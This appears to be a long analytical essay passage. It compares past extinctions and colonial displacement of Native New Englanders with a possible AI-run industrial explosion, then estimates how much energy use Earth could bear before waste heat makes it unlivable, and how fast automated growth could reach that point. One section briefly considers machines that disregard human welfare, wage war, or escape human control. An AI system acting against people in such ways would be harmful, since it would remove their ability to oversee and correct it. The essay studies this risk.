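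The pattern of losses fits his view fairly well. Large animals disappeared at different times on different continents, often after people arrived, and many of them had survived earlier swings between warm and cold. Large mammals also breed slowly, so even light hunting can push deaths above births. The study that counted the 351 species found that the size of the human population predicted the extinctions with 96% accuracy, while past climate predicted them no better than chance.

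However, archaeologists have found little direct evidence of the hunting. Donald Grayson and David Meltzer reviewed 76 North American sites in 2002 and judged that 14 had strong evidence that people hunted the extinct animals. All 14 involved mammoths or mastodons, although more than 30 genera vanished from the continent. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that large-mammal numbers in North America followed changes in temperature rather than human population growth.

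People may also have changed the habitat with fire. Gifford Miller and colleagues measured carbon in ancient Australian eggshells and found that emus and a giant flightless bird, *Genyornis*, both ate plenty of grass until about 50,000 years ago. The emus then switched to shrubs and survived, but *Genyornis* died out. Miller's team suggested that fires set by people had turned a mix of trees, shrubs and grass into scrub.

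The worldwide timing of the extinctions makes some human role likely. But timing alone can't distinguish the effects of killing animals from those of burning land, because both would have begun when people arrived. In North America, the climate was also changing quickly at about the same time.

### Colonists and their livestock

The colonisation of New England is in some ways a better comparison than any animal extinction, because the people who lost their land could see what was happening and said so. In the early seventeenth century, Native communities in southern New England grew maize, beans and squash, and moved with the seasons to hunt, fish and gather. They burned the forest undergrowth, which made travel easier and attracted deer.

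In *Changes in the Land* (1983), the historian William Cronon described how English farming undid this way of living. Colonists cut down the forest, fenced their fields and often treated land without fences or permanent buildings as if nobody owned it. With the trees gone, the ground was hotter in summer and colder in winter, snow melted sooner, and streams that had flowed all year began to flood in spring and dry up in summer.

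Domestic animals did much of the damage, as Virginia DeJohn Anderson showed in *Creatures of Empire* (2004). English colonists let their cattle and pigs roam. The cattle trampled Native fields, which had never needed fences. The pigs broke into stores of maize, ate the nuts that deer and people relied on, and rooted up clams at low tide. Colonial courts sometimes awarded compensation, but they increasingly expected Native farmers to put up fences, which made it harder to move fields and villages.

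In 1642 the Narragansett leader Miantonomi urged other Native peoples to unite against the English. A colonist recorded him as saying that "their hogs spoil our clam banks, and we shall all be starved". Hogs eating the clams is a simple case of exploitative competition. A stream drying up because colonists felled the trees is habitat degradation, and fencing off land to keep others out is closer to interference. Native people faced all three pressures together, and most of these pressures led to hunger.

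But disease, not hunger, caused most of the Native deaths. An epidemic swept the coast between 1616 and 1619, before the first English families settled at Plymouth and before any cattle arrived. Smallpox followed in 1633. Cronon estimated that the Native population of New England fell from more than 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 in 1675. Colonists also killed hundreds of people in a single attack on a Pequot village in 1637, and killed or enslaved thousands more in King Philip's War of 1675–76.

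Livestock and land clearing therefore explain much less of the death toll than disease does, but they help explain why the survivors could not recover their numbers on their old land. Growing herds needed more pasture, so colonists kept asking for more land, and trampled crops were among the grievances that led to the war in 1675. A population that has already lost most of its members to one cause can be displaced by pressures it might otherwise have withstood.

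### How far the comparison applies to machines

People, unlike orangutans, can foresee harm and resist it. Native New Englanders complained to the courts, built fences, took up pig-keeping, made alliances and fought. They still lost most of their land. Miantonomi understood the danger early, but his rivals captured him the next year and killed him with the colonists' approval. Foresight is of limited use without the power to act on it, but people today would start with much more power because they own the land, make the laws and control the machines. That advantage would matter most at the start of an industrial explosion, before they came to depend on the machines or lost control of them.

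A stronger population can also choose to hold back. Penny Langhammer led a review of 665 conservation trials, and Mongabay reports that two-thirds of the measures improved biodiversity or slowed its decline. People show this restraint partly because they need pollinators, fish and clean rivers, and partly out of concern for other species, which machines or their owners might or might not share.

Several of the main causes of past extinctions have no obvious counterpart in a machine economy. Machines do not eat people, so they would have no reason to hunt them as sailors hunted the sea cow, and they would not accidentally bring rats or smallpox. They could still kill people deliberately in a war. The remaining causes are mostly land conversion and the release of by-products.

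By-products might also do more harm than they have done so far. People tolerate heat and bad air little better than other large mammals do, so they would have been choking long before they made the air unbreathable for orangutans. This shared weakness may be one reason why pollution and climate change rank below farming and hunting. Machines that did not need crops, fresh water or cool air would not share it, so they could probably let the environment deteriorate further than the human record suggests. Physicists can estimate fairly well how much industry it would take for waste heat to do such damage.

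## How much energy can be used on Earth before waste heat makes it unlivable?

The world could use roughly 200 to 500 times as much energy as it does now, or about 4 to 10 petawatts, before waste heat alone warmed the planet by 6°C. Rapid warming of this size could destroy many of the ecosystems that people depend on. At about 7 to 21 petawatts, the warming would reach 12°C, and the regions where most people live would at times be too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors. Probably somewhere between 10 and 30 petawatts, the atmosphere could no longer shed the extra heat, and the planet would keep warming until the oceans evaporated.

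The lower figures for 6 and 12 kelvin are the better guide because they include climate feedbacks that amplify warming, which the higher figures leave out. All the figures apply to energy that is new to the Earth's surface, which means fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion, and power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat per watt delivered.

### Earth's heat budget

At Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface facing the light receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, but its surface area is four times that of the disc, so the average is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of this. The other 238 watts per square metre warm the planet, and in the long run Earth radiates the same amount back to space as infrared.

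Earth currently absorbs slightly more energy from sunlight than it radiates to space. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) puts the absorbed sunlight at 239.4 watts per square metre and the outgoing radiation at 238.5. Over the whole Earth, the gap of 0.9 watts per square metre comes to about 460 terawatts, or 23 times world energy use. Greenhouse gases are the main cause of this gap, since today's waste heat adds only 0.04 watts per square metre.

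Balbi and Lingam write the balance at Earth's surface like this:

S(1 − A)/4 + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴

The right-hand side is the infrared radiation the surface gives off at T kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 288 K (15 °C), roughly the present average, the surface radiates 390 watts per square metre.

The left-hand side is what the surface receives. In the first term, S is the 1,360 watts of sunlight and A is the reflected share, 0.3, so the term equals 238 watts per square metre. The second term is the greenhouse effect. The atmosphere absorbs a fraction ε of the surface's infrared radiation and sends half of that back down. If ε is 0.78, this returns 152 watts per square metre, bringing the total to 390. The last term, Q, is the waste heat.

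Moving the greenhouse term to the other side gives 238 + Q = (1 − ε/2)σT⁴. Without waste heat, the right-hand side of this equation equals 238 when T is 288 K. Dividing the first case by the second removes ε and σ, and leaves a formula for the warming:

warming/288 K = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1

The fraction Q/238 compares waste heat with absorbed sunlight. The formula takes a fourth root because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface that is 1% hotter in kelvin radiates about 4% more. Earth can therefore shed much more heat without becoming much hotter. According to this formula, a petawatt of new energy use, or about 2 watts per square metre, would warm Earth by 0.6 kelvin.

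### How the climate amplifies the warming

The formula assumes that a warmer Earth would reflect as much sunlight and trap as much infrared as it does now. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and sea, and clouds also change. Balbi and Lingam accept that their formula therefore underestimates the warming.

Climate scientists sum up these feedbacks in one number, the extra radiation that Earth sends to space for each kelvin of warming. If that number is λ, then

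warming = Q/λ

λ can be estimated from how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.7 watts per square metre of heating, according to *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (Gomez-Leal, Kaltenegger and colleagues, 2019). *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) reports that climate models generally warm by about 3 kelvin in response. Dividing 3.7 by 3 gives about 1.2 watts per square metre for each kelvin. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment gives almost the same figure, 1.16, with a very likely range of 0.51 to 1.81.

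For small amounts of warming, the simple formula is equivalent to setting λ to 3.3. Feedbacks therefore make each watt of waste heat warm the planet nearly three times as much as the formula predicts.

Carbon dioxide traps heat throughout the atmosphere, whereas factories release heat near the ground in certain places, so λ might differ somewhat for waste heat. *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke, 2016) suggests that the difference is small for the global average. The study used a climate model to compare 3% more sunlight with a rise in carbon dioxide that had the same heating effect. The planet warmed by about the same amount and in a similar pattern in both cases, but the study did not test heat released at the surface.

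The table shows how much new energy use would warm the planet by a given amount under each formula. The multiples are relative to present use of 20 terawatts.

| Warming | Waste heat, simple formula | Energy use, simple formula | Waste heat, with feedbacks | Energy use, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 3.3 W/m² | 1.7 PW (85 times today) | 1.2 W/m² | 0.6 PW (31 times) |
| 6 K | 20.5 W/m² | 10.4 PW (520 times) | 7.2 W/m² | 3.7 PW (180 times) |
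| 12 K | 42.2 W/m² | 21.5 PW (1,080 times) | 14.4 W/m² | 7.3 PW (370 times) |
| 42 K | 172 W/m² | 88 PW (4,400 times) | formula no longer valid | formula no longer valid |

The range for λ makes the right-hand column uncertain by about a factor of two. Warming of 6 kelvin could take between 1.6 and 5.5 petawatts, and warming of 12 kelvin between 3 and 11. Even the highest of these values are only about half of what the simple formula allows, so the two formulas are not equally good.

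Greenhouse gases also reduce the amount of waste heat that can be released. If total warming since pre-industrial times had to stay below 6 kelvin, heating from all causes could reach 7.2 watts per square metre, taking feedbacks into account. The greenhouse gases already in the air account for 2.7 of this, leaving 4.5 for waste heat, or 2.3 petawatts over the whole Earth.

Both formulas give the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle. The oceans take up heat slowly, so the full warming would arrive decades or centuries after the industry that caused it.

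### How much warming people could survive

The 6-kelvin threshold comes from computer simulations that the ecologists Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw published in 2018. They built virtual Earths whose species depended on one another for food, then heated or cooled the planets. A species could die out because the temperature no longer suited it or because it had lost the species it ate. The chain reactions caused by lost food made the loss of life up to ten times worse than the temperature alone would have. Balbi and Lingam infer from this work that rapid warming of about 6 kelvin might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide.

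This is the weaker of the two thresholds, because the species were invented and nobody can test such a collapse on a real planet. Earth has also been much hotter than this. Goldblatt and colleagues note that it was around 10 kelvin warmer than now during the Eocene, about 50 million years ago, and forests and mammals flourished then. But that warmth built up over a very long time, while waste heat from an industrial explosion would arrive quickly. Speed probably matters as much as the final temperature, since at least two mass extinctions coincided with temperature changes of about 10 kelvin.

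The effect of a biodiversity collapse on people is also unclear. Most of their food comes from a few dozen crops and animals, which farmers could move or breed to tolerate heat. Pollinators, fisheries and soil life would be much harder to replace. At 6 kelvin of warming, the heat itself would not kill people in most places, but ecosystems might no longer support billions of them.

The 12-kelvin threshold depends on human bodies and is easier to check. A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through the skin, which is usually about 35 °C. When the air is hotter than the skin, only evaporating sweat can cool the body, and humidity limits how well that works. Wet-bulb temperature measures this limit as the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in given air. It can be read from a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth with air moving over it. Air at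 45 °C and 50% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C.

In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber reasoned that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for more than a few hours. Sweating could not cool the skin below that temperature, so heat would build up in the body even if the person sat naked in the shade in front of a fan. In their climate simulations, such conditions began to appear in some regions at about 7 kelvin of global warming and spread to the regions where most people now live at 11 or 12 kelvin.

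With 12 kelvin of warming, cold regions and high mountains would stay below the limit, and the worst conditions elsewhere would be seasonal. But people might abandon a place that is lethal for only part of the year, and farm animals face much the same limit. Balbi and Lingam cite a 2021 study by Senthold Asseng and colleagues, who found heat stress across many species once warming exceeded 10 kelvin.

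Later experiments suggest that 35 °C is too optimistic. In 2022, Daniel Vecellio and colleagues at Penn State University tested 24 healthy young adults in a heated chamber. The volunteers swallowed temperature sensors and did light activity while the researchers gradually made the air hotter or more humid until each person's internal temperature began to climb. This happened at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31 °C in humid air, but at only 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air, because people could not sweat fast enough to get all the cooling that dry air allows.

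The experiment measured when volunteers could no longer keep a stable body temperature. This becomes dangerous if it continues for hours, but the volunteers were not close to death at that point. In 2023, Jennifer Vanos and colleagues used models of the human body to calculate the limits of survival. These ranged from about 26 to 34 °C for young adults and from about 22 to 34 °C for older ones, depending on humidity and whether people were in the sun.

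These findings lower the estimate of how much industry people could tolerate. If the wet-bulb limit is 4 degrees lower than Sherwood and Huber assumed, and wet-bulb temperatures rise about as fast as the global average, then the conditions they predicted at 12 kelvin of warming would arrive at about 8. With feedbacks, that much warming takes about 5 petawatts instead of 7. This adjustment is rough because wet-bulb temperatures do not rise equally fast everywhere.

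Air conditioning would let people survive above all these limits, but only while the power stayed on, and crops and animals outdoors would have no protection. Whether a planet where people must stay indoors counts as livable depends partly on the definition, but its open fields could hardly feed the present population.

### When the atmosphere can no longer shed the heat

Balbi and Lingam also consider a warming of 42 kelvin, which would raise the average temperature to 330 K (57 °C). By their formula, this would take 88 petawatts of waste heat. Around that temperature, many climate models enter a moist greenhouse state, in which water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere. Sunlight splits the vapour there, the hydrogen escapes into space, and over geological time the oceans disappear. Gomez-Leal and colleagues found a slightly lower threshold of 320 K in a model that, unlike earlier ones,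 included ozone.

However, 88 petawatts is far too high. To stay in balance with that much waste heat, Earth would have to radiate 238 + 172 = 410 watts per square metre, which a moist atmosphere cannot do.

Earth's surface now sends some of its infrared radiation straight to space, mainly at wavelengths of 8 to 13 micrometres, which water vapour hardly absorbs. As the oceans warm, more water evaporates, and eventually there is enough vapour to block these wavelengths too. Radiation then escapes only from a layer high in the atmosphere, above most of the vapour. Further warming adds vapour below this layer but hardly changes the layer's temperature, so the surface can get hotter without the planet losing more heat.

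If Earth receives more energy than it can radiate to space, it enters a runaway greenhouse, in which warming continues until the oceans have evaporated. Goldblatt and colleagues calculated that an atmosphere of pure water vapour can radiate at most 282 watts per square metre. Goldblatt and Watson had earlier put the limit at about 300. Measurements over the warmest parts of the tropics also show outgoing radiation levelling off, at about 274 to 280.

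Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, so a limit of 280 leaves room for 42 more, and a limit of 300 leaves room for 62. Across Earth's surface, that is 21 to 32 petawatts of waste heat, or roughly 1,100 to 1,600 times present energy use. The simple formula reaches 280 watts per square metre at 12 kelvin of warming, so its figure for 12 kelvin is at the edge of its valid range, and its figure for 42 kelvin is beyond it.

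Carbon dioxide is much less likely than extra heating to cause a runaway greenhouse. It warms the surface, but as Goldblatt and Watson explain, it does not increase the amount of energy Earth has to radiate. Extra heating does increase that amount, whether it comes from a brighter Sun or from the planet itself. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) describes a natural equivalent of waste heat. The gravity of a nearby star can squeeze and stretch a planet enough to heat its interior, and this heat can push the planet into a runaway that starlight alone would not have caused.

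### Why the runaway could start earlier or later

The subtraction above leaves out dry regions, which let more radiation escape, and clouds, which trap some of it. *Abrupt Climate Transition of Icy Worlds* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the limit rises from 292 watts per square metre in saturated air to about 340 at a relative humidity of 45%. Clouds then trap about 30 of this, which leaves 310. On that estimate, a runaway would take about 37 petawatts of waste heat if the planet kept absorbing the same amount of sunlight.

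But a warmer Earth would absorb more sunlight, because it has less ice to reflect it and more water vapour to absorb it, and this reduces how much more waste heat it can take. Goldblatt and colleagues included this effect in a model of a single column of air, using a brighter surface to represent low clouds. They found that a pre-industrial Earth could take only about 24 watts per square metre of extra heating, or 12 petawatts, before it became unstable. With the greenhouse gases expected by 2100 under very high emissions, the limit fell to 18 watts per square metre, or 9 petawatts. In a still more extreme case, it was 8 watts per square metre, or 4 petawatts.

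A very different method gave almost the same result. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) gradually brightened the Sun in a three-dimensional climate model, which can represent winds and dry regions. The climate stayed stable until average sunlight reached about 375 watts per square metre, compared with 341 now. If Earth absorbed 70% of the extra sunlight, it would gain 24 watts per square metre, again equivalent to 12 petawatts. Near this limit, parts of the continents reached about 100 °C.

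In *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023) found the same threshold of 375 in a later version of this model, and 400 without carbon dioxide. They raised the sunlight in large steps and were not trying to find the exact threshold, so their result is only weak confirmation.

Estimates from other models differ more. Gomez-Leal and colleagues describe an older calculation, for a single column of air, in which the runaway starts at 6% more sunlight, equivalent to about 7 petawatts. They also describe a three-dimensional model in which the climate was still stable, though extremely hot, at 19% more sunlight, equivalent to 23 petawatts. Most of the difference comes from clouds and humidity. Therefore, 20 to 30 petawatts is a reasonable first estimate, but the runaway could well start at about 12.

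The climate may also change suddenly before it reaches a runaway greenhouse. Popp and colleagues modeled a planet covered entirely by ocean and found that its average temperature jumped from about 25 °C to more than 57 °C when they raised sunlight by between 3% and 5%. As the planet warmed, winds weakened, and high clouds spread over the tropics and trapped more heat. At very high temperatures the clouds became thicker and reflected more sunlight, so the climate settled in a hot state instead of running away.

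The equivalent waste heat would be only about 4 to 6 petawatts, but the planet in Popp and colleagues' model started about 6 kelvin warmer than Earth. Warming Earth by that amount would take about 7 watts per square metre, bringing the total to roughly 7 to 10 petawatts. This is close to the amount that would warm Earth by 12 kelvin with feedbacks. If the model is right about the clouds, the real warming at that level could therefore be much larger than 12 kelvin.

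### Whether the damage could be undone

People would die long before a runaway greenhouse effect ended. If waste heat exceeded the limit by 10 watts per square metre, the oceans would take around 20,000 years to evaporate. The surface would keep warming until it reached roughly 1,400 to 1,600 K, when it would be hot enough for radiation to escape at shorter wavelengths that water vapour blocks less effectively. The machines producing the heat would probably fail well before then.

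Switching off the machines might not stop a runaway greenhouse once it had begun. Goldblatt and colleagues found that a steam atmosphere without clouds would absorb up to 294 watts per square metre of present-day sunlight while radiating only 282. Once Earth had such an atmosphere, sunlight alone could keep it hot. Clouds might reflect enough light to prevent this, but nobody knows how they would behave.

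The smaller jump in Popp and colleagues' model was also hard to reverse. With 3% more sunlight, the planet could be in either the cool state or the hot one, depending on which state it started in, and a hot planet cooled again only when sunlight fell below that level. As with the rise of oxygen, a similar jump caused by waste heat might therefore persist even after industry shrank back to a size that was once safe.

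Estimates that ignore the limit on outgoing radiation can be far too high. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) defines a "Kelvin limit" at which waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C. Its figures give a limit of about 440 petawatts, partly because its equations start from about 255 K, Earth's apparent temperature from space, instead of the surface temperature of 288 K. Starting from 288 K would halve the result to 220 petawatts, which is still many times more heat than a moist atmosphere could shed. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that Earth would become unlivable for people long before it reached 100 °C.

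### Which figures are reliable

The present-day figures for world energy use and Earth's radiation are reliable, because energy statistics and satellites measure them well. The simple formula is reliable as an optimistic estimate that leaves out feedbacks. With feedbacks, the estimate of 0.6 petawatts for 1 kelvin of warming is accurate to within about a factor of two, because it describes a climate not very different from the present one and agrees with what scientists know about warming from carbon dioxide.

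The figures for 6 and 12 kelvin of warming are less certain because λ may change as the planet warms. Popp and colleagues compared their model with two other advanced models, and all three became more sensitive to heating at high temperatures. This began at an average temperature of about 300 K in their model and about 310 to 315 K in the other two. Since 12 kelvin of warming would bring Earth to 300 K, the 7.3-petawatt figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

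The runaway threshold is the least certain number. Low clouds reflect sunlight, and losing all of them would make Earth absorb about 25 more watts per square metre, according to Goldblatt and Watson, which is as much as the entire safety margin in some of the models. Nobody expects all low clouds to vanish, but climate models were built for much smaller changes, and there are no observations of a hotter Earth to test them against.

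### Earlier estimates of waste heat

In 1961 the Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that the heat from human energy use would become comparable to the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. As he wrote in 1969, "all the energy used by man is transformed into heat". His forecast would require energy use to grow by about 5% a year, roughly the growth rate in the 1960s. From 1964 to 2024 it grew by an average of only 2.1% a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith.

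In 1975, Sebastian von Hoerner, an astronomer who worked on the search for extraterrestrial life, suggested that waste heat might limit the growth of any technological civilisation, since the laws of thermodynamics are the same on every planet.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson returned to this question in 2008. He estimated that if energy use kept growing at its usual rate, its waste heat would warm Earth by about 10 kelvin in 350 years. The simple formula gives the same answer for growth of 2% a year. With feedbacks, about a third as much energy would cause the same warming, some decades sooner.

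These estimates treated Earth as a single surface with one temperature. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, 2009) instead added waste heat to a full climate model in the places where people use energy. It found no clear continental warming from present waste heat or from its projection for 2040, but one scenario for 2100 warmed some continental regions by 0.4 to 0.9 degrees.

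Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with this model for the continental United States and western Europe. They entered Flanner's projected heat of 1.2 watts per square metre and got a warming of 0.36 kelvin, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in his simulations. They consider this good agreement, but the test is not a strong one, because the formula describes a whole planet that can lose heat only to space, whereas winds also carry heat out of a single region. Despite this, the regions warmed more in the simulations than the formula predicts, which is consistent with the formula leaving out important feedbacks.

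### Why industrial regions would overheat first

Waste heat is already spread very unevenly. When the global average was only 0.028 watts per square metre, it was 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. These regional figures were as much as 40% of the local heating effect of carbon dioxide, according to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from UCAR, an American atmospheric research organisation. Toshiaki Ichinose and colleagues estimated in 1999 that waste heat in central Tokyo exceeded 400 watts per square metre during the day, more than the average sunlight that Earth absorbs.

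Tokyo remains habitable because the wind keeps replacing its warm air with cooler air from the sea and the surrounding countryside. On a continent full of factories, most of the air reaching an inland city would already have picked up heat from other industry, so the same heat per square metre would warm that city more than it warms Tokyo.

The effects of waste heat could be uneven. A petawatt of new energy use would eventually warm the planet by an average of about 1.6 kelvin, including feedbacks. If the industry occupied 1% of Earth's surface, an area somewhat larger than the European Union, it would release almost 200 watts per square metre there. People living in or near that area would face a much larger change in climate than the global average.

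*Seasonal Climatic Effects and Feedbacks* (2018) reports that Flanner found clear increases in yearly temperature wherever waste heat exceeded 3 watts per square metre. Industry spread evenly over all the world's land would reach that level at about 450 terawatts, only 22 times present energy use. The paper also mentions research suggesting that waste heat may already have contributed to extra winter warming in northern Asia and North America. This is plausible because the layer of air that mixes near the ground is often shallow in winter, so a given amount of heat warms it more. But greenhouse gases and natural swings in the weather also affect winters there, so the causes are hard to separate.

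A few degrees of local warming could determine whether people can live safely in hot, humid places. Around the Persian Gulf and in parts of South Asia, wet-bulb temperatures already come close to 35 °C for short periods, and they often exceed the limit of about 30 °C that Vecellio and colleagues found. Dense industry could make such a region dangerous to live in even while global energy use was well below a petawatt and average global warming was less than 2 kelvin.

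## How soon could rapid growth reach the heat limit?

If world energy use doubled every year from today's 20 terawatts, it would reach the level that eventually warms the planet by 6 kelvin in seven and a half to nine years. At 2% growth a year, close to the average since the 1960s, it would take about 260 to 315 years. The timing therefore depends much more on the speed of growth than on the exact limit. If the limit were twice as high, energy use that doubled every year would reach it one year later.

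Energy use could double every year only if AI and robots did nearly all the work, and nobody knows when that will be possible. The oceans would also delay the warming. These dates are for energy sources that add new heat, such as nuclear power, and not for solar panels on the ground.

### AI's energy use today

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an analysis by the International Energy Agency. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 0.055 terawatts, and only part of it goes to AI. Data centres account for about 1.5% of the world's electricity use but less than 0.3% of its total energy use. Their waste heat averages about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

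The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the year's increase at 17%, compared with 3% for electricity use as a whole. At 17% a year, data centre consumption doubles every 4.4 years. The IEA projects slightly slower growth, to between 950 and 1,000 TWh in 2030, and expects bottlenecks in the near term. Even 1,000 TWh a year is an average of only 114 gigawatts, so data centres alone are no threat to the Earth's heat budget for decades. The danger would come from the much larger industry that AI might one day run.

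### How fast automated industry could double

In their note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two calculations of how fast robots would multiply at first. One is based on how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers held about $2.10 of buildings and machinery for every dollar of value they added that year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. This ignores the cost of labour and the time needed to build a factory, which is often more than a year. But automated factories could run day and night, and they think better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They end up with a doubling time of about a year or less.

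Davidson and Hadshar's other calculation starts from the price of a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched the better human workers and ran around the clock could do six times as much work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They consider this too optimistic, because today's robot makers spread the cost of a factory over many years, while a rapidly growing industry would have to keep building new ones. They raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

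Neither calculation is precise, and the note's appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

The comparison of factories with their output has another weakness. It counts breweries and clothing factories, which add value but do not make machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, avoided this problem by tracking what each industry needs from the others. Suppose that making one unit of output a year uses up a units of materials, wears out d units of equipment and requires a stock of b units of equipment. Whatever is left over can become new equipment, so the economy grows at the rate

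g = (1 − a − d)/b

With the made-up values a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and b = 0.7, g is 0.57 a year and output doubles every 1.2 years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes the same calculation for about 400 US industries at once. Binder used government tables for 2017 and replaced the workers with robots and computers, but left production methods unchanged.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) estimates that output would double in 1.2 years at present working hours, or in about half that time if every plant ran without a break. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as the paper assumes, a doubling would take 2.1 years. These figures assume that all output goes into growth. If people consumed half of it, a doubling would take about 1.7 years.

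The two estimates agree, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between factories and their output, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his work.

Growth might also speed up. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if the machine economy changed its methods. It would need no offices, for example, and it could build cheaper machines that wore out sooner. Because robots would make labour cheap again, it could also return to some methods from 1947, when US factories used more workers and less machinery.

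Davidson and Hadshar go much further by assuming that practice keeps making robots easier to build. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and suppose that the Earth could support 10¹⁴, or about 12,000 for each person alive. Each robot would use 100 watts, like a human body, and together they would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Production would have to grow a billionfold. In other industries, output typically has to double between one and five times to halve the cost. If halving the cost of robots takes three doublings, the middle of that range, the number of robots would eventually double every few hours. If it takes five, the number would double every few days. If it takes only one, the number would double in less than a second, an implausible result that shows such a long extrapolation can't be trusted much.

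One estimate puts the fastest plausible doubling time for industry at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Growth might not get that fast if infrastructure stayed slow to build.

Their limit of 10¹⁴ robots is hard to defend as safe. The robots alone would use 10 petawatts, without counting the mines, factories and computers that support them. Their reasoning is that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced "significantly more energy" than it receives from the Sun. But about 7 petawatts, less than 4% of incoming sunlight, would be enough to warm the Earth by 12 kelvin.

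### What could slow the growth

Some tasks might still need people. Binder replies that if one task in 20 did, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks. That may be right, but 20-fold growth would raise energy use only to about 400 terawatts, too little to warm the planet by 1 kelvin. Reaching the 6-kelvin level would take at least 180-fold growth, so machines would have to do all but about one task in 180. A small amount of work that machines could not do could therefore limit the warming, even if it did not prevent an economic upheaval.

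Construction takes time too. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In Part 3, Binder uses a simple model in which equipment starts working only after a delay of L years. If the economy would grow at a rate k without the delay, it actually grows at the rate g that satisfies

g = k e^(−gL)

If k is 0.8 a year, a delay of six months lowers g to about 0.59 and lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14. If machines become ten times better at making machines, k rises to 8, but with the same delay g rises only fourfold, to 2.4 a year. The doubling time is then three and a half months, compared with one month without the delay. Delays are therefore a serious problem for a forecast of doubling in days, but only a modest one for a forecast of yearly doubling.

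Minerals would probably slow growth less than fuel would. Binder expects miners to need two to three times as much equipment for each tonne of copper or nickel as they exhaust the best deposits, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this would hardly slow growth. Building an economy four times as large, however, would use up most of the remaining oil. He estimates that, at wartime working hours, switching from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 17.

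The time solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them also limits how fast solar power can grow. If this takes p years, the energy supply cannot grow faster than 1/p a year. Today's large solar farms take about a year, so they could not double in less than eight months even if nothing else limited their growth. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* (2026) describes a design for a much lighter system, with panels of thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and replace after a year. Including batteries and long power lines, this system would generate the energy used to make it in about 10 days. After adding factories and delays, Binder estimates a minimum doubling time of about 16 days.

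That design depends on parts that nobody has made at scale, including a type of solar cell and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only a few hundred hours. A petawatt of such power would need about 880 million tonnes of copper, out of known reserves of 980 million, and twice the known reserves of tin. Binder himself thinks that complex products such as robots and chips might take longer to multiply than solar panels. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* had expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck but doubted that they would prevent fast growth.

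A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, raised a broader objection. They argued that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because his tables describe what an economy could do if its owners put nearly everything into growth. A doubling time of one to two years looks feasible for an economy that has automated almost everything, but doubling within weeks is much more speculative.

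### From doublings to dates

Growing from 20 terawatts to a power P takes log₂(P/20 TW) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives how long it takes. In the table, the lower figure in each range includes climate feedbacks and the higher one leaves them out.

| Eventual warming | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
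| 1 K | 5.0 to 6.4 | 5 to 6 years | 10 to 13 years | 170 to 225 years |
| 6 K | 7.5 to 9.0 | 7.5 to 9 years | 15 to 18 years | 260 to 315 years |
| 12 K | 8.5 to 10.1 | 8.5 to 10 years | 17 to 20 years | 300 to 355 years |

If energy use doubled every year, it would take about two and a half years to go from a level that would eventually cause 1 kelvin of warming to one that would cause 6. A government that waited for the problem to become obvious would have very little time to negotiate limits.

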